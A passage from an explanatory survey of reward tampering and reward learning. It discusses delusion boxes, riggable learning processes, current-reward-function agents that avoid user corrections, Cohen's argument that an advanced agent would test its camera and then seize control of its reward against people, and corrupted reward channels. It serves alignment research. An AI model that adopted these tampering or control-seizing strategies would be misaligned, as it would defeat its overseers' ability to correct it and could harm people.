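The unconstrained agent chooses the deluded state because it has a value of 1, compared with 0.8 for the alternative. The constrained agent is not allowed to choose it, because B and C differ in that state. Designers do not have to list the ways an agent could tamper with a sensor, since the test uses only the agent's own predictions.

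Some faulty sensors pass the test. In the chess example, both functions predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 is permissible there. Under Everitt and Hutter's definition, the same sensor fails after a loss, because one function then predicts 1 and the other −1, although they write that it would pass. A sensor that reverses the sign of the reward is more worrying. If the two functions were equally probable, the agent would expect 1 and −1 with equal probability after a loss, whether or not the sensor reversed them, so the reversed sensor would pass and the agent would learn the wrong function.

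The theorem shows only that the agent has nothing to gain from such faults. To conclude that it will learn the true function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. They must also deal with functions that refer to the sensor. A function that equates value with the sensor's reading fits every reward, accurate or not, and gives the agent a direct incentive to delude itself. They suggest that such functions may have too little prior probability to matter, or that designers could exclude them from the candidate functions. Excluding them requires someone to identify the sensor within the agent's model of the world.

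Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a toy model with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensors: a working sensor, one that reversed the sign of the reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. The constrained agent chose only from permitted actions, and under most settings these all led to states with a working sensor. The result confirms that the calculation works when the agent's beliefs are correct and the designers know some honest states. The experiment doesn't test whether a learned model would have such beliefs.

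How to specify C remains an open question. The theorem requires B and C to agree in every honest state. If the agent becomes better at predicting rewards than C allows for, even honest actions will fail the test. One option is to derive C from B, using a few states that designers know to be honest. In each of these states, the probability of a reward must equal the total prior of the functions that assign that reward to the state, which gives a set of equations for the priors. With ten functions and seven possible rewards, at least two states are needed, and two well-chosen ones were enough in the experiment. The other option is to derive B from C, but designers would then have to specify how every state distorts the reward. If they could do that, the agent could maximise the inner reward directly and would not need the constraint.

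Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if B and C agree only approximately, or if no prior over the chosen functions matches B. Their theorem also covers only a single action. For longer periods, they reject letting the agent score every future state by its current beliefs about u. Such an agent would try to avoid learning, for the same reason that Armstrong's agent would not ask about cake.

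### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask which learning processes an agent can manipulate over any number of steps. They define a learning process as a rule that gives every reward function R a probability P(R | h) for each complete history h. The definition covers learning from rewards, answers to questions and any other evidence.

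The process is uninfluenceable if the agent is learning a fact about its environment. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ), one set for each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The history then affects the agent's beliefs about R only through its beliefs about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, which is a weaker property. A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the reward function the agent ends up with is, on average, the same whatever policy it follows.

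Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, the process is uninfluenceable because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be either career, the process is unriggable, because banker has a probability of 0.5 whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable. In an environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child would accept either answer as final, so banker and doctor would both have to be the correct function. If the child knows in advance that the parents will give these two answers, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

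Rigging can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the banker function gives a reward of 10, the doctor function gives 1, and both subtract 1 if the child asks the mother. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking the mother instead of the father lowers the reward from 10 to 9 under the banker function and from 1 to 0 under the doctor function. But the child scores each choice with the reward function it would learn from that parent's answer. Asking the mother therefore scores 9 and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks the mother.

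Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice of this kind. They also prove a converse, that the reward functions of any riggable process can be replaced, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice.

An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play in a chess game. The reward function normally favours the agent's colour, but before the toss the agent can arrange for it to favour the opponent's. White is equally likely to be the favoured colour whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. If the agent wins half its games when it tries and can always lose on purpose, the reversal raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

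A further theorem is that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process can use reward functions that nobody would have picked as the objective. For the child whose parents answer independently, it uses 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function in the environment where both parents would say banker.

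Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what the message would otherwise have been.

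The researchers tested the idea in a small grid where an agent can walk to money, to a stethoscope or to either parent. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope. Until the agent asks a parent, it assigns each function a probability of 0.5. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as the correct one. They did 1,000 training runs for each setting.

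| What the agent knows | Reward the standard agent expects | Its reward by the correct function | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it goes straight for the money and avoids both parents, because either would tell it to become a doctor. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and follows his advice even when the mother would have disagreed.

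The counterfactual agent avoids all three mistakes, but its designers had to choose the default policy, which determined whose answer counted. They would also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can use, the same difficulty Hibbard faced with his specifications. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance and lose some of their ability to correct mistakes later.

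### Judging the future by the current reward function

The agents so far all try to discover the right objective. Another approach accepts the agent's current reward function and removes the agent's incentive to change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this and several related designs with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables can affect which. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to its reward, and even then the incentive may not exist.

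Their test case is a grid with a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent can push the objects around, and at each step it receives

θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so they intend θ₁ to be 1 and θ₂ to be −1. But the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares each switch one of the numbers between −1 and 1.

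An ordinary reward maximiser sets both numbers to 1 and pushes everything into the goal area. It then receives 3 per step, although the intended function would give it 1 − 2 = −1.

The alternative, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that can rewrite their own code. At each step, the agent predicts the outcomes of various plans and scores all the future states with its current reward function, so a later change to θ does not affect the score of the present plan. Hibbard's agent judged changes to its utility function in the same way. But at a later step the agent will use the reward function it has then, so it may undo its earlier work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then remove them after a correction.

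Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions. One takes into account that its later actions will follow a later reward function. The other plans as if it will keep using its present reward function, and is mistaken whenever that function changes. The table shows what these two versions and two uninfluenceable learners do in the test if each finds its best policy.

| Agent | What it does in the grid | What it has an incentive to do to the reward function or the user's data |
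| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both numbers to 1 and gathers everything | Change the function |
| Current function, allows for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Preserve the function |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds | Nothing |
| Learns the intended function directly | Goes to the user, then gathers diamonds | Make the data more informative |
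| Learns what a safe policy would have led the user to choose | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | Make the function more informative about that choice |

The agent that anticipates later changes to its reward function behaves as its guarantee describes but still fails the task, because the function was wrong from the start and the agent protects it from the user's corrections as well as from tampering. The agent that does not anticipate changes lets the user correct its function, but it would also do nothing to prevent an accident from altering it. The choice between the two depends on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger.

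In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment with a different version of the grid, in which the reward function correctly rewards diamonds at first. The agent can push a word that defines the reward, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, so that the function rewards rocks, which are more plentiful. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and gather rocks. The researchers gave a second agent two learned value functions, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and it followed whichever matched the current reward. This agent left the word alone and received less reward than the standard agent, but did better at gathering diamonds. If it had pushed the word by accident, it would have switched to gathering rocks.

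The guarantees for agents that use the current reward function rest on two assumptions about it. The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might rewrite it to convince others that it will cooperate. It must also score states of the world without regard to which reward function is in force. The agent that accounts for later changes needs a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never see the later functions.

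The two learning agents need versions of all three assumptions, and each has a further weakness. An agent that learns the intended function directly never observes the intended reward, so its designers must tell it how the user's data depend on that function. They might assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but that assumption fails for data the agent has tampered with. If the assumed relation is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The counterfactual agent can learn from experience how the user makes corrections, provided the user would behave the same way under the safe policy. But it may ignore a correction the user would not have made under that policy.

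Both also have an incentive to gather information, which could be harmful if, for instance, the agent forces the user to answer questions. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns the intended function but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing a process that went wrong.

None of this prevents the agent from feeding false observations to an unchanged reward function. In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. This is a small delusion box, and Everitt and colleagues examine two ways to deal with it.

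The first is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, then there is provably a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In this grid, the policy is to step up, step right and stop. But designers who could write down such a reward function could usually program the policy directly.

The second way, Hibbard's, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. The agent then has no incentive to tamper with its model of the world if three conditions hold: the agent ignores later changes to the model, the reward function stays fixed, and the model is private. But the reward function must also match the way the model represents beliefs. Suppose a model represents 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model lists the same two possibilities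 in the opposite order. A fixed reward function would then favour the wrong outcome, much as in de Blanc's ontological crises. A reward based on histories or beliefs also cannot depend on a fact that has not affected the agent's observations.

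## Whether observations can separate the intended state from the signal

Value reinforcement learning relies on a prior over objectives, which the designers have to supply. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. Its designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

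### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so any remaining trouble comes from getting it to the agent. An engineer points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has no ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that reward.

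Telling the agent in words to make the world better would be simpler. Cohen does not think this is impossible, but he has seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions as intended. Today's language models follow written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from rewards, and the same question arises about those rewards.

Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen so far. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The names refer to how far each thing is from the agent's own computation. There are other candidates, such as the number that travels down the wire. While nothing blocks the camera's view, the two numbers are equal, so ordinary observations don't change the agent's initial probabilities of, say, 0.9 for the distal model and 0.1 for the proximal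 one.

To separate the two, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

| | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The wiring determines the result in advance. The box can affect the agent only through the camera, so whenever the number on the box differs from the number the camera sees, the reward matches the camera's number, just as it depended on the button and not the apricot.

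The designers could try to run the test first and label it as a mistake, for example by holding up the paper during training and pressing a button that means "this is not your real reward". But then a slightly longer proximal model fits, in which the reward is the number the camera sees except when someone presses the button. Cohen thinks that enough interventions like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he would like someone to investigate whether this is feasible.

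Whether the test is worth the agent's while depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and a successful test would let the agent show the camera a 1 from then on. The test takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. Over N steps, it expects 0.6N if it does not test and

(N − 1) × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.64(N − 1)

if it does. Testing is better once N exceeds 16. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards should not bother, since it would expect 2.56 instead of 3. If it gave the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, it would have to care about the next 1.5 billion steps or so before the test paid.

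After the test, the agent knows that its reward depends on what the camera sees. A sheet of paper would work for a while, but people would notice and switch the agent off. To keep its reward at 1 for a long time, it would have to stop them from interfering. Cohen expects it to keep adding defences, even a system for deflecting comets, because each one makes it slightly more likely that the reward will stay at its maximum. Nothing in the agent's objective penalizes using energy for this, including energy that people need to grow food.

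### Six assumptions

Cohen states the argument with six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent, and each supports a particular step.

| Assumption | Step that needs it | Where it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human | It considers both models of its reward | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine does well |
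| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It is willing to run a test | Agents that assume the worst about anything new |
| 3. The distal model is not vastly more plausible than the proximal one before any test | The test might reveal something useful | Chess programs |
| 4. Experiments cost little | The test is worth its price | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
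| 5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of the reward | It can protect the camera from people | Agents in a sealed room |
| 6. It beats less capable opponents in any contest it can win | People fail to stop it | Cohen sees little room for exceptions |

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "I am on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it judges that I have won", and the program could hardly test the second hypothesis by moving pawns. An agent that does office work already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little. How strongly trained networks favour simple hypotheses is a separate empirical question.

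Cohen has designed an agent that violates Assumption 2. It keeps many models of the world that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. Some model will usually predict disaster for a plan unlike anything tried before, so the agent sticks to familiar actions. He thinks nobody is likely to build such an agent by accident.

Another exception is an agent that values only the next hour of reward. It has little time to take over anything, but it might tamper with the clock that ends the hour, so a safe limit depends on how long that tampering would take. For Assumption 5, Cohen proposes shutting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent communicates with the operator by text and values only the reward it gets before the door opens. It could still deceive the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from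 what the operator did after leaving. People outside would benefit only from what the operator had understood.

In a forum post, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen puts the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more. He gets this figure by adding up the chances of surviving by different routes, using deliberately optimistic estimates. People stopping dangerous systems accounts for 48 percentage points and a lack of careless developers for 3. Only 10 come from the possibility that every such system violates at least one assumption. These are one researcher's guesses, and most of the total concerns law and politics, which are unrelated to the box and the camera.

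The logical part of the argument is also limited, because the test with the sheet of paper refutes only the claim that the reward always equals the number on the box. After any number of tests, an agent could still believe that the number on the box is what matters, and that the reward matches it unless something blocks the camera. Cohen's agent disregards the number on the box because it chooses actions by the reward it predicts, and only what the camera sees matters for that prediction. The main dispute is whether trained agents would choose actions that way.

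### Whether trained agents want reward

The interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Cohen about an objection from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who argues that trained agents generally don't want reward. Turner reasons that common training methods use reward to adjust a network, making the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to give a reward each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Training doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek the button unless that tendency helped produce the action.

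Later, the robot may become intelligent enough to understand the button. It will then use the dispositions it already has to judge whether to press it. Pressing the button would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, so it declines. Hibbard gave the same kind of reason for not taking methamphetamine.

Training agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they require the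 agent to explore everything. A robot that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself, and a sensible robot can avoid trying the button for the same reason that people avoid trying heroin.

Turner accepts that this reasoning does not apply to every design. In the discussion of *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, a reader pointed out that AIXI maximises reward directly, as do programs that search through possible future moves, and that systems like AlphaGo combine search with learned heuristics. Turner agreed about AIXI but did not consider it an architecture anyone has produced. He has also acknowledged that a language model may already represent ideas about reward when reinforcement learning begins, which makes it more plausible that training would strengthen them.

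Cohen answers by setting aside the word "reward" and considering an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to learn what counts as success, and it can learn this only from something it observes, such as the score. Such an agent treats certain observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations. Cohen doubts that anything could collect reward far better than any human, across many kinds of task, without trying to. Turner would say that a program simply wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen regards these as the same claim, but thinks his version makes it clearer that the outcome requires an enormous bias towards the distal model.

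He does not think evolution is much of a counterexample either, because it is slow and responds only to what has happened. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, find which policies would do best there, and adjust the agent in advance.

A reader of the forum post responded with the example of a monk. The monk can work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation and would change what he wants. He declines them for that reason. His model of the source of his reward is as good as Assumption 1 requires, but he is not pursuing reward.

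Cohen replied that he had meant Assumption 1 to cover agents that deliberately model where their reward comes from, and he regretted that the wording did not make this clear. He also argued that if an agent refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimising reward whatever its deeper motive. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably go to prison if he tried to enter the White House, which one can do without knowing why Snowden would try.

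The first reader answered that the monk does model the source of reward and still does not seek it. A competent agent can learn from its surroundings how to get things done while its final goals stay the same. Another reader added that someone who plays video games does not want a high score obtained by cheating. This is hard to answer, because the gamer and the reward maximiser behave alike until they get a chance to forge the score. Success at unfamiliar games therefore shows that an agent can learn from a score, but not that it would value a forged one. The Snowden comparison assumes an attempt to get in, which the monk example gives reason to question.

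Cohen's conclusion is better supported for agents that choose each action by predicting future reward, as AIXI does. Turner's objection also does not make the button safe, because an agent that cares only about rubbish may still want control of the button to stop people from using it to change what the agent cares about.

### Agents that keep learning

Turner's robot can protect its values by staying away from the button, but an agent that keeps learning throughout its life may come across new sources of reward without looking for them. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have proposed building powerful agents that learn mostly from their own experience. The rewards would come from measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and the user's feedback would adjust how the agent combines these measurements.

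In a 2025 reply, Steven Byrnes distinguishes such an agent's reward function, which responds to events after they happen, from its learned value function, which evaluates plans beforehand. Training makes the value function approximate the reward function in situations the agent has experienced. For a new kind of plan, such as editing the reward function, the two may give different results, and the value function determines whether the agent goes ahead. The reward function can correct the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan. Byrnes again uses the example of the drug that people decline to try. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they edit their reward function to match their values.

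This fits Byrnes's view that an agent trained with a visible reward button will come to value the button press. The agent will seize the button if it can, but it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. But if it ever did, the reward would update its value function and it would want to do it again. So in Byrnes's view, the agent ends up valuing a conspicuous event somewhere between the box and its own input.

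A reader objected that this depends on the agent having just the right intelligence. A stupid agent would be content with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a still cleverer one would want the wire instead. Byrnes answered that continual learning would teach the agent not to value the videos, because no reward follows them, and that nobody becomes addicted to a drug by understanding how it works. This is a good reply to the worry about understanding, but it gives less protection against accidents. If a visitor walked past Cohen's camera with a large "1" printed on a T-shirt, the agent would receive the reward without having planned any test, and its value function would change accordingly.

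None of this reassures Byrnes about the proposal itself. An agent that valued its user's heart rate and daily step count might force the user to exercise. Feedback would only let the agent switch from valuing one combination of measurements to valuing another, and he expects every combination to lead to dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody, himself included, knows what it is.

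### When any reward may be wrong

Even an agent that wants only the true reward has to find out what that reward is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how far it can succeed. As in value reinforcement learning, the agent sees only a possibly distorted version of the true reward, but here it acts over many steps. In state s it observes R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), where Ṙ(s) is the true reward and Cₛ is the corruption function, which corresponds to Everitt and Hutter's delusion function. This model is called a corrupt reward Markov decision process. The corruption can come from tampering, a bug or a badly chosen reward. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In another, a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game went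 round in circles hitting the same targets and lost every race. Corruption of this kind is worse than random noise because it does not average out, and the robot would observe a reward of 1 every time it stood in the shower.

If any true reward function can occur together with any corruption function, the problem has no good solution. Every policy then provably has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. Suppose a robot spends each of 100 steps in one of two rooms and observes a reward of 1 in both. In one possible world, the true reward is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. In another, the values are swapped. The robot's observations are the same in both worlds, so its behaviour is too. If it spends k steps in the first room, its regret is 100 − k in the first world and k in the second. The larger of these is at least 50, which is half the worst possible policy's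 regret of 100.

The same argument works in general. Each true reward function has a mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, and corruption can make the two look identical. Any policy's regrets under the two reward functions add up to the gap between the highest and lowest total reward that any policy could earn, so one of the regrets must be at least half that gap.

The theorem shows that an agent needs some assumption about where its rewards are reliable, and that it can't get this assumption from the rewards. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. The theorem doesn't imply that agents do badly in a typical world.

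Everitt and colleagues next make the plausible assumptions that the designers have made certain states safe, that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt, and that the agent can move freely among plenty of states with high true rewards. They then compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats it only as evidence of the true reward and maximises the expected true reward. Even so, in some classes of worlds, both agents do about as badly as possible. With 100 states and rewards between 0 and 1, their worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step. The first agent goes wherever the observed reward is highest. The second cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value that seems the best sign of a high true reward, and in the worst case it gets that value from a corrupt state.

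An agent can reduce this risk by not always seeking the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse a "quantilising" agent, which visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, and stays there. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and the other assumptions hold, a suitable threshold limits the agent's regret to about 0.06 per step. They also tested the agent on a small grid in which some tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0.

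| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The observed rewards are almost the same, so nobody could have used them to tell which agent was doing the intended task. The quantilising agent's true reward also varied a lot between runs, because the agent sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed on it. The method depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. That assumption seems reasonable for a fixed grid, but much less so for an agent that can invent new ways to tamper with its sensors.

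### Evidence gathered elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, the agent's only evidence about the shower's reward comes from the corrupted sensor. People can evaluate states they are not in. Somebody in a kitchen, for example, can say what they think of a robot that stands in the shower all day. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s may receive a report on the reward of another state s′. Reports received in a corrupt state may be false about any state, including that one.

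The example has two states, say a kitchen and a study. Each is worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports in the kitchen | Reports in the study | Possible true rewards (kitchen, study) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own room only | Kitchen 0 | Study 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms | Kitchen 0, study 1 | Kitchen 0, study 1 | (0, 1) |

The agent knows that at most one room gives a false report. With feedback about its own room only, it can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both reports to be false. With feedback about both rooms, it can rule out everything except (0, 1), because any other answer would require false reports from both rooms.

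If the reports from two rooms disagree, the agent needs a third to tell which is right. If it hears in the kitchen and the study that standing in the shower is worth 0, and in the shower that it is worth 1, the majority must be right, since at most one of the three rooms is corrupt. In general, an agent that maximises expected true reward will eventually have an average regret of zero if it can travel between the states and can get reports about every state from either at least one state it knows to be safe, or more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. The result does not help an agent that maximises observed reward, which would still go to the shower for the observed reward of 1 even if it knew that the true reward was 0.

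Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to compare sources of data. Careful human evaluations can meet the conditions if the agent receives the evaluations in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work. Stories can also meet them, because stories can describe any situation and the agent can hear them almost anywhere. However, the agent might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. Inverse reinforcement learning is less secure, since a person's action gives information only about the states it might lead to.

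They show how this can go wrong with two states and an agent that sometimes misperceives what the person does. In the second state, the agent always sees the person choose the action that favours staying there, but half the time the person ends up in the first state. One explanation is that the person likes the second state but can't reliably stay. The other is that the person is trying to leave and succeeds half the time, while the agent misperceives the attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations. Watching the person in the first state wouldn't help the agent choose between them, because the person's actions there don't affect where they go next. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it concludes that the person likes the second state, and stays there for good.

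Reports from several states don't help if those states are all corrupt and agree with one another. Suppose the robot can learn about the shower only in the shower, the bathroom and the laundry, and receives the same report in all three, that standing in the shower is worth 1. The reports may be accurate, or damp may have damaged the sensor in all three rooms and the shower may be worth 0. The robot would observe the same thing in either case, however often it visited each room. If the sensor were damaged everywhere but the designers had told the robot that at most one room was corrupt, it would confidently conclude that the shower was worth 1, and the majority rule would make this mistake look well supported. One report about the shower from a dry kitchen known to be safe would show which explanation was right.

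The assumption that only a few states are corrupt suits faulty sensors, since the fault depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. It fits less well for people who misjudge a situation in the same way wherever the agent asks them, and it is also doubtful for an agent that can take over all its inputs. Once Cohen's agent controls the camera, the microphone and the network connection, it can make every later report indicate that all is well, and those later states have the same structure as the three damp rooms. Any evidence against those reports would have to come from before the takeover, for instance from asking people about the plan while the camera still had a clear view of the box.

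## Which rewards fit the same behaviour or preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do, so it needs no reward signal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for AI as finding the reward function that a person is maximising, given a model of the environment and a record of the person behaving optimally in it. Copying the behaviour is little help once circumstances change, but an agent that knows what a driver wants can work out how the driver would handle an unfamiliar road.

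Most of the theorems below assume that the agent sees every state and action correctly, and even then many reward functions remain.

### Why zero always fits

Ng and Russell derived an exact test for whether a reward function fits, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. Number the actions so that the person always takes action 1. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

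(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the transition probabilities for the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount per step of delay. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state. The test is therefore whether the person's action leads, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to.

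A reward of zero everywhere passes the test whatever the person did, because the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reward of 5 everywhere also passes, because every state then has the value 5/(1 − γ).

To choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb. They preferred functions that make the person's action much better than the next best one, and functions that are zero in most states. The preference for a large gap excludes the zero function, but nothing in the behaviour supports either rule. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the remaining ambiguity with someone who moves from A to B, and who may either like B or dislike A.

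### Potential shaping

Some of the remaining functions look very different but always recommend the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a large family of them. Take any potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

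[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀). The return of every trajectory from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

For example, suppose an apricot can be in a crate, in an agent's hand or on a plate. When it is in the crate, the agent can pick it up or wait. When it is in the hand, the agent can put it back or put it on the plate, which ends the task. The true reward is 1 for putting it on the plate and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. Let the potential be 1 for the crate, 5 for the hand and 0 for the plate.

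| Step | True reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Pick up | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Put back | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Put on plate | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

Putting the apricot on the plate is still the best choice under the shaped rewards, even though they make the agent seem to love picking up apricots and hate putting them on plates. Starting from the crate, picking up the apricot and putting it on the plate earns 3.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −0.1. Waiting forever earns −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and so does picking it up and putting it back forever. With the true reward, the three totals are 0.9, 0 and 0. Shaping lowers each total by 1, the potential of the crate, so their order stays the same.

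Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number can lead to a best policy that is worse under the original reward in some environment. In a particular environment, though, many other changes may be harmless.

### What noisy choices add

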